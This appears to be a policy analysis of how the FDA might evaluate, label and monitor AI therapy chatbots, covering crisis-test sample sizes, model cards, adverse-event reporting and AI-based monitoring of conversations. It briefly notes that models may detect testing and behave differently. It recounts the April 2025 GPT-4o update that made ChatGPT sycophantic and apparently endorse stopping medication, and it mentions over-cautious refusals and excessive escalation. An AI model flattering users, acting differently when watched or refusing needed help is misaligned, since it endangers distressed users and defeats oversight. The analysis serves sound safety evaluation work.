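A popular product could plausibly encounter 10,000 crises. At the rate of safety interventions in the Therabot trial, an app with about 70,000 equally unwell users would need that many interventions over the length of the trial. Not all of these would be for emergencies. The FDA has not said how many missed crises it would tolerate.

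The calculation also assumes that the 300 conversations are independent. If a company writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, the chatbot may pass all ten versions or fail all ten. In the worst case, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 10 percent.

Real conversations may be harder for a chatbot than scripted ones, even if it is tested on many scripts. A clinician writing a script about suicide tends to include a recognizable sign. Real users may joke, hint, misspell words or deny what they said a minute earlier. The warning may come after hours of friendly conversation, in slang that the scriptwriters did not know. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully. The rule of three accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for scripts that are unrepresentative of real conversations. WSGR notes that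 the FDA asks companies how they would account for such differences between synthetic and real data.

A test with deliberately provocative patients could also make a chatbot look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Companies should therefore report results for typical and adversarial conversations separately.

A chatbot could also avoid missing any crisis by sending everyone to a crisis line, which is why the FDA would count excessive escalation as a failure. Suppose 15 of every 10,000 conversations involve a crisis, which is close to the share of weekly ChatGPT users whom OpenAI flagged for possible suicidal planning. If the chatbot wrongly raises an alarm in 2 percent of the other conversations, it will produce about 200 false alarms for 15 real crises. Patients with diagnosed depression would have more crises, so the ratio would be less extreme, but a useful passing score would still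 have to limit both missed crises and false alarms.

Existing models may not meet even the 300-conversation standard. At the 16 percent lapse rate of the best model on *DistressBench*, a company would expect about 48 lapses in 300 conversations. Most of the lapses on *DistressBench* were partial, so the result would depend heavily on whether partial lapses count as misses. The company should have to decide that before testing begins.

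### Five ways to confirm the results

Because benchmarks may not predict how a device performs with real users, the FDA is considering a second stage. Innolitics lists five methods, in order of increasing rigor and patient exposure. The FDA says a prospective study might not always be necessary. But for a therapy chatbot, the first four methods leave out most of what a patient would want to know.

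The simplest method is retrospective evaluation, in which the maker runs the device on data already collected from real patients. This works well for software that analyzes scans, because the software's output doesn't change the scan. In a conversation, however, each message depends on the reply before it. Running a chatbot on a transcript of a patient talking to a human therapist can show how it would answer one message, but not what the patient would have written next.

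Shadow deployment has a similar problem. The device runs during actual care, and the maker records its outputs without letting them affect the patient. A chatbot could draft replies alongside a counselor on a text line, and experts could compare its drafts with the counselor's replies. This would be a good test of whether the chatbot notices danger in real messages, but it would not show whether patients come to trust it, follow its advice or get better.

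Standardized patients are actors trained to present a case consistently, as in medical school exams. They can respond to what the chatbot says and keep going for an hour, so they are well suited to testing crises that would be unethical to stage with real patients. They are also expensive, so a company probably couldn't use them for thousands of conversations. In the fourth method, clinician adjudication, experts judge how the device handled real cases. This could catch bad advice that a patient found comforting, but it depends on the experts agreeing with one another.

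The maker of a chatbot that claims to treat depression would probably have to run a prospective study, ideally a randomized trial, before the FDA could authorize it. Only a study that follows patients as they use the product can show whether their depression lifts. Older therapy apps already have to supply clinical data, and Covington finds no sign that the FDA intends a separate standard of evidence for generative devices. It is not yet settled whether the FDA would accept less proof before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward.

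The size of the trial depends on the expected benefit. The broadest analysis of generative chatbots found an average effect on depression of 0.21 standard deviations. A trial with two equal groups would need about 360 people in each group, before allowing for dropouts, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. For an effect of 0.4, about 100 in each group would be enough. Even the larger trial could miss rare dangers. If none of its roughly 360 chatbot users had a serious injury, the true rate could still be nearly 1 in 120. A company would therefore need both the trial and the crisis tests.

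The FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes and on what a device should be compared with. WSGR lists options for the comparison, including a panel of qualified clinicians and the typical performance of clinicians in practice. For some products, the FDA might evaluate the clinician and the AI as a team, which would suit a chatbot that reports to a therapist but not one that patients use alone.

Another option is to compare the device with the care a patient would otherwise get, including delayed care or none. This would be the most lenient choice for a therapy chatbot, because a company could succeed by showing that its users do better than patients on a waiting list, a comparison the FDA's advisers warned against.

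## What would its maker have to tell users, clinicians and the public?

The maker of an authorized therapy chatbot would have to supply directions for using it safely, and the FDA would normally publish a summary of the evidence behind its decision. In draft guidance, the FDA has recommended that makers of AI devices disclose much more, including the data behind the model, its error rates and its performance in different groups of patients. Even if finalized, these recommendations would probably help clinicians and researchers more than a person in distress, who is unlikely to read a label.

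### The status of the recommendations

The recommendations appear in the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It covers any device that relies on an AI model, so it would apply to a therapy chatbot that counts as a device. But the FDA's worked example is a program that screens heart recordings for an invented "Disease X", and a chatbot company would have to adapt much of that example.

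The FDA does not appear to have issued a final or revised version of the draft by early December 2026. In April, the FDA's Michelle Tarver said the agency was reviewing comments so it could finish the document, according to MedTech Dive (2026). The only change since then is its move to the top of the agency's priority list, which Taylor reported in October. The draft is also partly out of date because it cites quality-system rules that the FDA has since largely replaced with an international standard. The agency said it would update those references.

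Existing regulations require a device sold without a prescription to have directions that let a layperson use it safely. For a prescription device, the directions have to work for the licensed practitioner. Under that rule alone, the maker of a prescription chatbot could write mainly for the doctor, even though the patient uses it alone at home. The FDA could close this gap for a chatbot that takes the De Novo route by requiring patient labeling in the special controls.

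### What the labeling would contain

Under the draft, the labeling would state that the device uses AI and explain how the AI serves the device's purpose. It would also describe the model's inputs, what its output means and how much the device does without human involvement. For a therapy chatbot, the inputs might include typed messages, questionnaire scores and notes from earlier sessions.

The FDA also wants separate descriptions of the data used to develop the model and the data used to test it. Both would cover where the data came from, how many people the data represent and how experts decided which answers were correct. How experts decided matters in mental health, where clinicians often disagree. The maker would report test results with confidence intervals and break them down by characteristics such as sex, age, race and severity of disease.

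Makers should list known limitations, even those too minor for a formal warning. The FDA's example is a model trained on only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. The equivalent for a chatbot might be that few people with postpartum depression took part in its trial.

A chatbot company may be unable to complete the section on development data. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that the company that builds a health product usually did not build the foundation model. The training data are also so large that the model's own developers typically cannot know everything in them. The chatbot's maker could describe the therapy dialogues it added, but perhaps little of the text the model was trained on before that. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper includes the option of confidential files from the model's developer,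 which could give the missing information to the agency but not to the public.

Patients would get their own material at a suitable reading level, covering the product's purpose, instructions, risks and limitations. The FDA counts patients as users if they operate the device or make decisions based on its output, even when a clinician is the main user. A maker that provides no patient material should explain how patients will manage without it.

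The draft treats labeling as one part of the user interface, which includes everything a person sees, hears or touches while using the device. The FDA recommends giving people information when they need it. This may be the most useful recommendation for a chatbot, since few people will leave a painful conversation to open a manual, but they may notice a button in the chat.

A maker that relies on the interface to reduce a risk should test whether people can find the information and act on it. The FDA expects a fuller study when a device involves a "critical task", meaning one that could cause serious harm if a user did it wrongly or not at all. Asking for human help in a crisis would probably qualify. But researchers would have to run that study mostly with calm volunteers, and finding a help button in a test is easier than deciding to press it in a real crisis.

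The FDA warns that badly designed tools for explaining a model can mislead people. Chatbots are especially prone to this because, when a user asks why they suggested something, they generate a fluent reason that may have little to do with how they produced the suggestion.

### What each audience would learn

| Audience | Where to look | What the draft would add | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
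| User | The app and its patient instructions | The role of AI, plus purpose, risks and limits in plain language | Technical detail left to the professional labeling |
| Clinician | Professional labeling | Study design, results by subgroup, degree of automation, adjustable settings | The maker's hidden instructions to the model |
| Public | Summary on the FDA's website | Type of model, data sets, demographics, plans for updates | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information |

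The FDA would see far more than users, clinicians or the public. An application would include the maker's full risk analysis, its cybersecurity tests and, where appropriate, a plan for monitoring the device after release.

Who writes the public summary depends on the route to market. For a De Novo device, the FDA publishes a decision summary, which it describes as an objective and balanced account of the evidence. For a 510(k) device, the company either writes the summary or files a statement promising to supply the information to anyone who asks. The FDA might therefore write the summary for the first therapy chatbot, and the makers of later ones might write their own.

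A company would probably keep its chatbot's hidden instructions and crisis filter settings confidential. It would have some reason to, because publishing the exact triggers could help people get around them. Outsiders have a stronger claim to the filter's error rates, which the company could publish without revealing how the filter works.

Under the draft, the maker could describe the type of model with a general term such as "transformer". Nearly all current language models are transformers, so readers would learn almost nothing from the term. The name and version of the foundation model would be more useful, since researchers could then look up tests of it.

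### A model card for a depression chatbot

A model card is a short, structured description of an AI model. The FDA suggests including one in both the labeling and the public summary but does not require it. The agency based its sample layout on research with non-technical readers. It also recommends a digital card whose sections expand when tapped, though the version in the public summary would be a fixed PDF.

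The card below is for an imagined prescription chatbot, and all its details are invented. The last column shows whether each entry follows the FDA's outline or is an addition that a mental health product would need.

| Entry | What the card might tell readers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Version 2.1, updated March 2027; uses a large language model | FDA outline |
| Foundation model | Name, version and supplier | Mentioned only in passing in the outline |
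| Intended use | Treats major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 and over, by prescription | FDA outline |
| Inputs and outputs | Reads typed English; writes its own replies, which no clinician approves first | FDA outline |
| Automation | Runs sessions alone; sends the prescriber a weekly summary | FDA outline |
| Benefit | In a 12-week trial of 720 adults, depression scores fell 1.1 points more than with a control app (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.8) | FDA outline |
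| Gaps in the evidence | Only 24 participants were over 65; the trial excluded people with a recent suicide attempt | FDA outline |
| Known failures | May agree with a mistaken belief; less reliable in long conversations | FDA outline |
| Development data | 40,000 dialogues written by therapists; the foundation model's full training data are unknown to the maker | FDA outline |
| **If you mention suicide** | The exercise stops and a button connects you to a counselor. In tests, the chatbot missed 10 of 1,000 scripted crises | Addition |
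| **Does a person read this?** | Nobody reads your messages as you write them. Staff later check a small sample | Addition |
| **If nobody answers** | The app shows other crisis services and tells your prescriber the next working day | Addition |
| **Cost of human help** | Free, at any hour | Addition |
| **Heavy use** | The app suggests a break after 45 minutes and reports very heavy use to your prescriber | Addition |

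The FDA's outline has no specific entry for a suicidal user or for whether a human reads the conversation. A conscientious company could fit the additions under broader headings, such as potential risks or instructions for use, but another could complete every heading and still leave a patient believing that someone is monitoring the conversation. The entries on cost and heavy use address concerns that the FDA's advisers raised when they discussed labeling.

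These entries also commit the maker to providing a service. A card that offers a counselor at any hour is dangerous if the company has too few counselors on a holiday weekend, so the FDA would need to check the company's staffing as well as the card's wording.

### Making the numbers understandable

Few patients can interpret a figure such as "99 percent sensitivity". The FDA's Disease X example uses patient counts instead of percentages. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease, and the software correctly identifies 168 of them. It also wrongly flags 136 of the 800 healthy patients.

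The imagined chatbot's maker could do the same. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 conversations involve a crisis, and that the chatbot misses 1 percent of crises and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of other conversations. It would recognize 99 crises, miss one and raise 198 false alarms. Clinicians could see from these counts that two in three alerts would be false, and patients could see that an alert does not prove something is wrong.

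Subgroup results need similar care because some groups are small. In the FDA's fictional example, the software detects Disease X in 85.3 percent of white patients who have it and 81.6 percent of American Indian and Alaska Native patients who do. Only 325 of the 25,000 patients, or 1.3 percent, are American Indian or Alaska Native. If a fifth of them have the disease, the 81.6 percent figure is based on about 65 patients, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The example leaves the subgroup confidence intervals blank, but the FDA tells companies to fill them in.

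Therapy trials have far fewer participants. If 360 people use the chatbot in a trial, a group that makes up 5 percent of them has 18 members. An accurate entry for that group would often be "too few people to tell", which is more informative than a precise-looking average.

A company can also make its results look better by choosing which cases to count. The FDA describes two hypothetical phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease. One appears more accurate because it rejects more photos as poor quality, and many of those photos are just hard cases. A chatbot's maker could get the same effect by leaving out conversations the chatbot refused to continue. The FDA recommends examining how many cases the software rejected and recalculating the results as if it had failed on all of them. Both figures would belong on a therapy chatbot's card.

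### Would disclosure protect a person in distress?

The FDA cautions that telling people about a significant clinical risk "alone may not be an adequate risk control". By that standard, a company whose chatbot often misses indirect references to suicide should fix the fault or restrict who can use the product, even if it also warns people about the fault.

To support disclosure, the draft mentions research in which model cards increased users' trust and understanding, and a finding that suitable information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. It doesn't name the studies. Better understanding is a benefit, but greater trust and willingness are less clearly good, because a person who trusts a chatbot more may also rely on it when it is wrong. An official-looking card could also make a weak product seem safer than it is.

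Telling people that they are talking to a machine may also have less effect than supporters of disclosure expect. Therabot's users became attached to it even though they had signed up to try a chatbot. If people are less guarded with a computer, as the research cited by Kuta and colleagues suggests, a reminder that the chatbot is a machine might encourage some users to open up. Opening up could help their treatment, but it is risky if they wrongly assume that someone will respond to what they reveal.

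Neither finding comes from a test of a notice. A direct test would randomly assign users to different notices, such as a single message at sign-up or a reminder during difficult conversations. Weeks later, researchers would ask users whether they remembered that no human was reading and what they would do in an emergency. They would also record whether users contacted anyone, since people can remember a warning and still ignore it.

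The evidence for changing the chatbot's behavior is more direct. An extra instruction reduced failures in the simulated *SAFE-Teen* conversations, and it did not depend on a distressed person reading or remembering anything. A company with limited money should probably spend it on improving the chatbot's crisis responses before improving the card's description of them.

Disclosure still helps people other than the patient. A psychiatrist who reads that the trial excluded people with a recent suicide attempt can decide not to prescribe the chatbot to someone who has just left the hospital. Researchers can compare products if the cards report the same measures. Other companies can see what evidence satisfied the FDA, which would make them less reluctant to apply early.

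Courts could use the documents too, though not always in the patient's favor. If a card lists missed crises as a known failure, a family could cite it to show that the company knew of the danger, while the company could cite it to show that it gave a warning. Either way, the court would have a dated record of what the company disclosed.

### Chatbots outside the device rules

None of these recommendations applies to a chatbot that is not a medical device. The maker of a wellness, companion or general-purpose chatbot does not have to give the FDA test results or write device labeling, and the agency publishes no summary of the evidence for the chatbot. Some state laws require a notice that the user is talking to AI, but that notice does not include how often the chatbot misses a crisis. In practice, makers of low-risk devices under enforcement discretion do not have to make these disclosures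 either, because the FDA does not review those devices before sale.

The FDA acknowledged in its 2025 background paper that the mix of medical devices and wellness apps has confused users, who may not know the difference. Fuller labels on authorized products could add to the confusion. A person comparing two chatbots in an app store might see a long list of failures for the authorized one and only friendly claims for the untested one, and conclude that the untested one is safer. Vaile Wright proposed to the FDA's advisers a public list of products, which would address this problem more directly than a longer label.

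## How would harm be noticed after a chatbot is released?

The maker of an authorized therapy chatbot would have to report deaths and serious injuries that the product may have contributed to, but only after someone at the company learned of them. The company would never learn of many of them, because people use these products alone and may not connect a decline in their mental health with an app. The FDA has therefore asked whether makers should also repeat their safety tests, have clinicians read samples of real conversations and use other AI systems to look for problems. It has also asked whether a closely monitored product could go on sale with less evidence.

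### What device makers must do now

Part 803 of the FDA's regulations covers reports of harm. Its main provision for companies, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, gives a manufacturer 30 calendar days to report information from any source that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. Part 803 shortens the deadline to five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has requested such reports in writing.

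"May have contributed" is a low threshold for reporting. If a patient's sister emails the company to say that the patient attempted suicide after a long session with its chatbot, the company probably has to report the attempt, even if it doubts that the chatbot was to blame.

Device makers must also collect feedback, handle complaints and deal with products that fail to meet their specifications. If a company finds a dangerous fault, it can recall the product voluntarily. RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* explains that separate rules require companies to notify the FDA of corrections and allow the agency to order a recall. A recall does not always require people to stop using the product. A chatbot company could correct a fault on its own servers overnight without most users ever knowing.

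The FDA can also order a company to study its product after release, under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The agency's guidance, *Postmarket Surveillance Under Section 522*, describes this as active, systematic and scientifically valid data collection. The FDA can order it only for certain Class II and Class III devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. A chatbot that treats depression could well qualify, since a user could die if it fails to detect a suicide plan.

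A chatbot might also qualify for FDA-ordered surveillance because of its younger users. ProPharma's *FDA Postmarket Surveillance Recommendations* notes that the FDA can order surveillance of a device that it expects to have significant use among children, even if the label does not mention them. This could apply to a chatbot authorized only for adults, because many teenagers already ask chatbots for mental health advice.

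None of these duties applies to a chatbot that is not a medical device.

### Why reports would miss much of the harm

The reporting rules work best when a device visibly malfunctions in front of a professional. If an infusion pump delivers ten times the right dose, a nurse can see the error, and the hospital must itself report a resulting death or serious injury. Neither a person using a therapy chatbot at home nor a psychiatrist in private practice has that duty. Ray Dorsey raised this gap at the FDA's November 2025 meeting.

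A company has the transcripts, but it may not know what is in them. Under the federal rule *21 CFR Part 803*, a manufacturer becomes aware of an event when any of its employees does. Software is not an employee, so a conversation that nobody has read might not start the 30-day reporting period. The FDA could argue otherwise, because the rule also covers information that a company "receives". Until the agency settles this, a company that reads many conversations will find more events to report than one that reads none, so it could look more dangerous in the public database.

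The international standard that the FDA now applies to device makers treats an electronic message alleging that a product is unsafe as a complaint. A user who types "talking to you makes me feel worse" to a chatbot has arguably made one. Because the message goes to the chatbot and not to the staff who handle complaints, the maker would need software that recognizes such messages and forwards them.

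Harmful replies also fit poorly into the legal categories. Part 803 defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A chatbot that warmly agrees with a patient's hopeless view of his marriage may be doing what its developers trained it to do, and it may do so without writing a single incorrect sentence. The regulation defines a serious injury as one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or impairment, or needs medical treatment to prevent such damage. A suicide attempt would often meet that definition, but three more months of depression might not, even though the product is meant to prevent them.

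The American Hospital Association told the FDA that reports contain too little information about problems specific to AI. In comments quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, it noted that the reporting tool has categories for malfunctions, injury or death but none for AI-specific risks. It said the system should cover bias, invented facts and declining performance. Without such categories, an analyst looking for cases in which a chatbot encouraged a delusion would have to search the written descriptions one by one.

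Even better forms would not show whether a chatbot caused the harm being reported. Suppose 100,000 people with depression use a chatbot for a year, and 1 percent of them would have attempted suicide without it. If the chatbot raised that risk by a tenth, there would be 1,100 attempts instead of 1,000. Nobody could tell from the reports which 100 attempts were extra. To detect the increase at all, researchers would need to compare the users with a similar group of people who did not use the chatbot.

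### What the FDA has asked about monitoring

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance recommends that makers of AI devices have a plan for monitoring performance after release. Guerrieri explained in her slides for the November 2025 meeting that changes in the data a device receives can create risks that are hard to identify. She also listed questions the agency had not answered about generative mental health products, including how makers should monitor them over time and whom they should notify when one does not work as intended.

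FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), issued that September, asked companies and hospitals which safety metrics they use, how they balance expert review against automated monitoring, what prompts a closer look, and how they respond when performance declines. The agency was most interested in methods already in use at scale in clinical settings. That was a sensible way to learn about software that reads scans, but there was little comparable experience with therapy chatbots because none had been authorized. Health records, one of the data sources the FDA mentioned, also contain little information about someone who uses an app without telling a doctor.

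The August 2026 discussion paper is more specific. According to Innolitics, it describes three main methods, and the FDA also asks whether other AI systems, which it calls "machine-based supervisory agents", could do some of the monitoring.

| Method | What it could reveal in a therapy chatbot | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the tests used before sale | The chatbot now fails crises it used to handle | New slang or new kinds of users |
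| Independent clinicians reading a sample of real conversations | Subtle faults, such as too much agreement | Rare failures |
| Tracking drift | A sudden change in conversations or referrals | The reason for the change |
| AI systems checking conversations | Many dangerous replies, soon after they occur | Faults that the checking system shares with the chatbot |

Repeated testing is the simplest of these. It is particularly useful after the underlying model changes. But if the chatbot has not changed, it should score about the same as before, even if its users have become much sicker. Innolitics proposed a partial remedy to the FDA in 2024, in which a language model would write new test cases to match the place where a device is used, and software would check the device's answers against the expected ones every night.

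Drift monitoring covers changes in users as well as in the chatbot. A company might track how long conversations last, how often users mention self-harm and how often the chatbot refers them to a person. With a million conversations a month, a fall in referrals from 1.5 to 1.4 percent of conversations would be far too large to be chance. Someone would have to read the conversations to find out whether users were healthier, the chatbot had stopped making unnecessary referrals or it was missing people in danger.

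### How many conversations would clinicians have to read?

Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is unsafe and clinicians review 500 chosen at random. The chance that all 500 are safe is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, so the reviewers have a 39 percent chance of finding at least one unsafe conversation. At that rate, a product with a million conversations a month would have about 1,000 unsafe ones, and the review would still probably find none.

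To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unsafe conversation, the clinicians would need to read about 3,000 conversations. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours. A successful company could afford this, but it would learn little from one unsafe conversation about how common the problem is. A single case in a sample of 500 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

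A small sample is even worse at showing that a product has deteriorated. If the unsafe share doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one unsafe case in a sample of 500 would rise from 39 to 63 percent. A company that found no unsafe cases one month and one the next could not tell whether the unsafe share had changed.

Software can check every conversation, but it makes mistakes. For example, a monitor might miss 10 percent of unsafe conversations and wrongly flag 1 percent of safe ones.

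| Per million conversations | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1 in 12 flagged conversations is unsafe, but the monitor still greatly reduces the clinicians' work. Reading all 10,890 flagged conversations would take about 900 hours, compared with more than 80,000 hours for the full million. If the clinicians have time for only 500, a random sample of the flagged conversations would contain about 41 unsafe ones, while a random sample of the full million would contain 0.5 on average.

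The 100 conversations the monitor missed are much harder to find, since they make up about 1 in 9,900 of those it did not flag. Clinicians would have to read nearly 30,000 unflagged conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. A company could instead feed the monitor scripted dangerous conversations and count how many it catches, but real users may be less obvious than the scripts. The company should therefore also keep reading some unflagged conversations, perhaps with extra attention to very long ones.

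The monitor may also share the chatbot's weaknesses. If both run on the same foundation model, the monitor may classify a harmful reply as supportive for the same reason the chatbot produced it. The FDA may expect AI graders used before sale to be independent, and independence would be just as valuable in monitors after release.

The speed of the response also matters. If a clinician reads an alarm the next morning, the company can still use it to correct the chatbot, but the person who was in danger has spent the night without help. To protect that person, a monitor would have to work during the conversation and have staff ready to respond, as Therabot's trial team did. The FDA would need to specify whether a monitoring plan is supposed to help the company correct the chatbot, protect the person using it, or both.

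Reading transcripts intrudes on users' privacy and reveals only part of what happened. A user who gets worse may stop opening the app, and their last conversation may look harmless. Regular questionnaires and calls to people who suddenly stop using the app would help, but those who do not respond may be the ones in most trouble.

### Who should do the monitoring?

The September 2025 request drew more than 100 comments, which MedTech Dive sorts into three camps. Device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. Hospitals and doctors wanted more monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. Patients wanted the results to be open and the measures to reflect their experiences.

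AdvaMed, the device makers' lobbying group, argued that the quality rules already provide strong tools and that duplicating them could undermine safety and innovation. This is partly true for a therapy chatbot, because a company with a good complaints process could add conversation reviews to it without separate AI rules. But the existing duties mostly begin when someone reports a problem, and some companies don't fulfill them properly. According to RAPS, complaint handling is among the leading problems that FDA inspectors have recorded under the newest version of the quality rules.

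A chatbot can become less safe without any change to its software, because the risk of a conversation depends heavily on who is using it. For example, a chatbot tested on adults with moderate depression could become less safe if people with psychosis started using it. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, another trade group, suggested that a "locked" model, one that does not change by itself, may not need special monitoring, but this is too optimistic for chatbots.

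The AHA wanted requirements for manufacturers that range from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on a device's risk. It told the FDA that many hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff to check AI tools themselves. The association has an interest in shifting this work to manufacturers, but it is right that they are better able to do it. The maker of a therapy chatbot has records of the conversations, while a doctor who prescribes it might see only a weekly summary.

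Andrea Downing, of the patient group Light Collective, described harms that rarely appear in standard reports, including extra appointments, delays in care, confusion about what the AI is doing, and distress when its output contradicts what people know about their own bodies. Distress and delayed care are among the main risks of a therapy chatbot, so a monitoring plan that counted only deaths and injuries would leave out much of what matters to patients.

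The FDA's August discussion paper reopened the question of how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies, according to Arnold & Porter. In its October comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for controls in proportion to a device's risk. Under that principle, a therapy chatbot that people with depression use on their own would face fairly demanding requirements.

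### Less proof before sale, more checking afterward

According to Innolitics, the FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring after release. Innolitics strongly supports the idea. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of people, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring, it says, takes place while the product earns money and can catch failures that nobody thought to test for. Innolitics sells regulatory services to such companies, and its author has campaigned for this change since 2024, but the argument about rare dangers is sound, because no affordable trial would reveal a danger that affects one user in 10,000.

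The objection is that patients would bear the risk while the company gathered its evidence. If a chatbot seriously harmed 1 in 1,000 users and 100,000 people used it before anyone noticed, about 100 would be seriously harmed. People who join a trial are told that the treatment is unproven, and staff monitor them, but someone who is prescribed a chatbot would reasonably assume that the FDA had already checked whether it works.

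Monitoring is also a poor way to establish whether a chatbot relieves depression. Without a comparison group, patients' scores could improve for months even if the chatbot did nothing for them. A company could solve this by continuing a randomized trial after release, but reading transcripts and tracking average scores would not be enough. Accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward is therefore easier to defend for rare harms, which a trial would miss anyway, than for benefit. A cautious version of this approach would require a proper trial first and then limit the number of patients until the early monitoring results were in.

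Lenz points to similar existing guidance, under which the FDA may authorize a device despite remaining questions about its effectiveness and collect the missing data later. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to do this. RAPS likewise reports that the FDA does not consider studies under section 522 a substitute for the information it needs before sale. A company also has up to 15 months after an order to begin surveillance, and by then a chatbot may be running on a different model.

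Accepting thinner evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward would protect patients only if the FDA followed up. Paragon Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) reports that the agency has called its surveillance authority limited and acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand this work significantly. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has said that the agency cannot oversee AI after release on its own. Paragon, a health policy think tank, favors a partnership in which companies have enough incentive to contribute voluntarily. That could work for sharing methods and data, but it is less convincing as the main safeguard for a product released on thinner evidence, because the company would have the most to lose from finding a serious problem.

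The FDA probably has the power to require some of this monitoring. The law lists postmarket surveillance among the special controls the agency can set for a Class II device, so the FDA could make conversation reviews and repeated tests conditions for the first therapy chatbot. It is less likely to have the power to accept less proof in return, because it must still have reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective when it authorizes the device. Lenz thinks the ideas for monitoring after sale may need new legal authority, a question the FDA has left open, while those for testing before sale seem to fit existing processes. She also notes that the current quality rules require retesting after release when a company changes its design, but a generative product's performance might decline without any deliberate change.

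### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA's TEMPO pilot already goes further than the discussion paper suggests. It lets selected companies supply devices for depression or anxiety that the FDA has not authorized, and it includes Limbic's voice agent. The pilot is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare program that was due to start in July 2026, according to McDermott's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot*. ACCESS makes recurring payments for managing a patient's chronic condition, based partly on results.

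FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* requires that a device be used alongside outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician and not present a potential for serious risk to patients. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten US manufacturers in each of four areas of medicine, including behavioral health. A company cannot use the pilot to sell the same device to the general public. The FDA also expects each company to apply for authorization eventually, using the data it has collected.

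The FDA may ask applicants for evidence that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help, along with a plan to reduce risks and monitor results. It also suggests interim reports on adverse events and new risks, for example every six months. The ordinary reporting deadlines would remain important, because six months is a long time to wait to learn that a chatbot mishandles crises. The FDA does not include those deadlines in its examples of requirements it may waive.

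Those examples include the rules on informed consent and ethics board review, which normally protect people in studies of unauthorized devices. The FDA decides case by case. If it waived both rules for an AI therapy product, patients would still have a clinician, but they might not learn that they were helping to test whether the product works. The requirement that a device pose no potential for serious risk is meant to make this acceptable, but it is hard to reconcile with the FDA's own minutes of the November 2025 meeting, which describe the risk of even a prescription chatbot for adults as substantial, though closer supervision could reduce it.

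TEMPO may show whether companies can monitor AI therapy competently and whether the FDA acts on what they report. It is less likely to show how much the therapy helps, because the agency asks for performance goals and a statistical plan but does not require a comparison group. Most Medicare patients are 65 or older, so even good results would reveal little about the teenagers and young adults who use chatbots most.

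## What happens when the underlying AI model changes?

A company that sells a therapy chatbot usually does not own the model that writes the chatbot's replies. If the model's owner alters or retires it, the chatbot may treat patients differently from one day to the next, and the company is still responsible to the FDA. A change control plan lets a company make some changes without a new application, but only if it can describe and test them in advance. The FDA has asked for ideas on how to handle changes made by the model's owner.

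### How a chatbot company rents its model

When a patient sends a message, the company's software typically adds hidden instructions, notes from earlier sessions and perhaps an exercise from the company's library. It sends this to the model owner's computers, which return a reply. The company's filters check the reply before the patient sees it. The company pays according to the amount of text and never holds a copy of the model.

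A small company that rents a model gets a far better one than it could build, but it gives up control over some of the chatbot's behavior. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the foundation model can influence when a product refuses to answer, what content it allows and how version control works. If the model's owner made it more cautious, it might refuse to discuss self-harm at all. Most of the owner's customers would hardly notice, but this would be a serious fault in a chatbot for depression.

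Model owners commonly let companies choose between a dated version of a model, which is supposed to stay the same until the owner retires it, and a general name that always points to the latest version. If a company uses the general name, its chatbot can change without anyone at the company doing anything, and patients may notice first. The owner usually warns the company before retiring a dated version, but the company then has to move its patients to another model by the owner's deadline.

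The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper also considers models that keep changing while in use, Arnold & Porter notes. This problem is less pressing for now because, according to Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, the FDA had not approved any device that learns continuously as of November 2024.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example of a harmful update is the version of GPT-4o that one of the FDA's advisers mentioned in November 2025. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had made ChatGPT validate doubts, fuel anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. The BBC reported an exchange in which ChatGPT appeared to endorse a user's decision to stop taking medication.

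OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and released the update. One cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies.

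A therapy chatbot's own instructions might have reduced the flattery, but a company that always used the latest version would have had only a few days to find out whether they had. Clinicians who read a sample of conversations once a month would have discovered the problem after it was over. A chatbot that stayed on an older, date-stamped version would have been unaffected.

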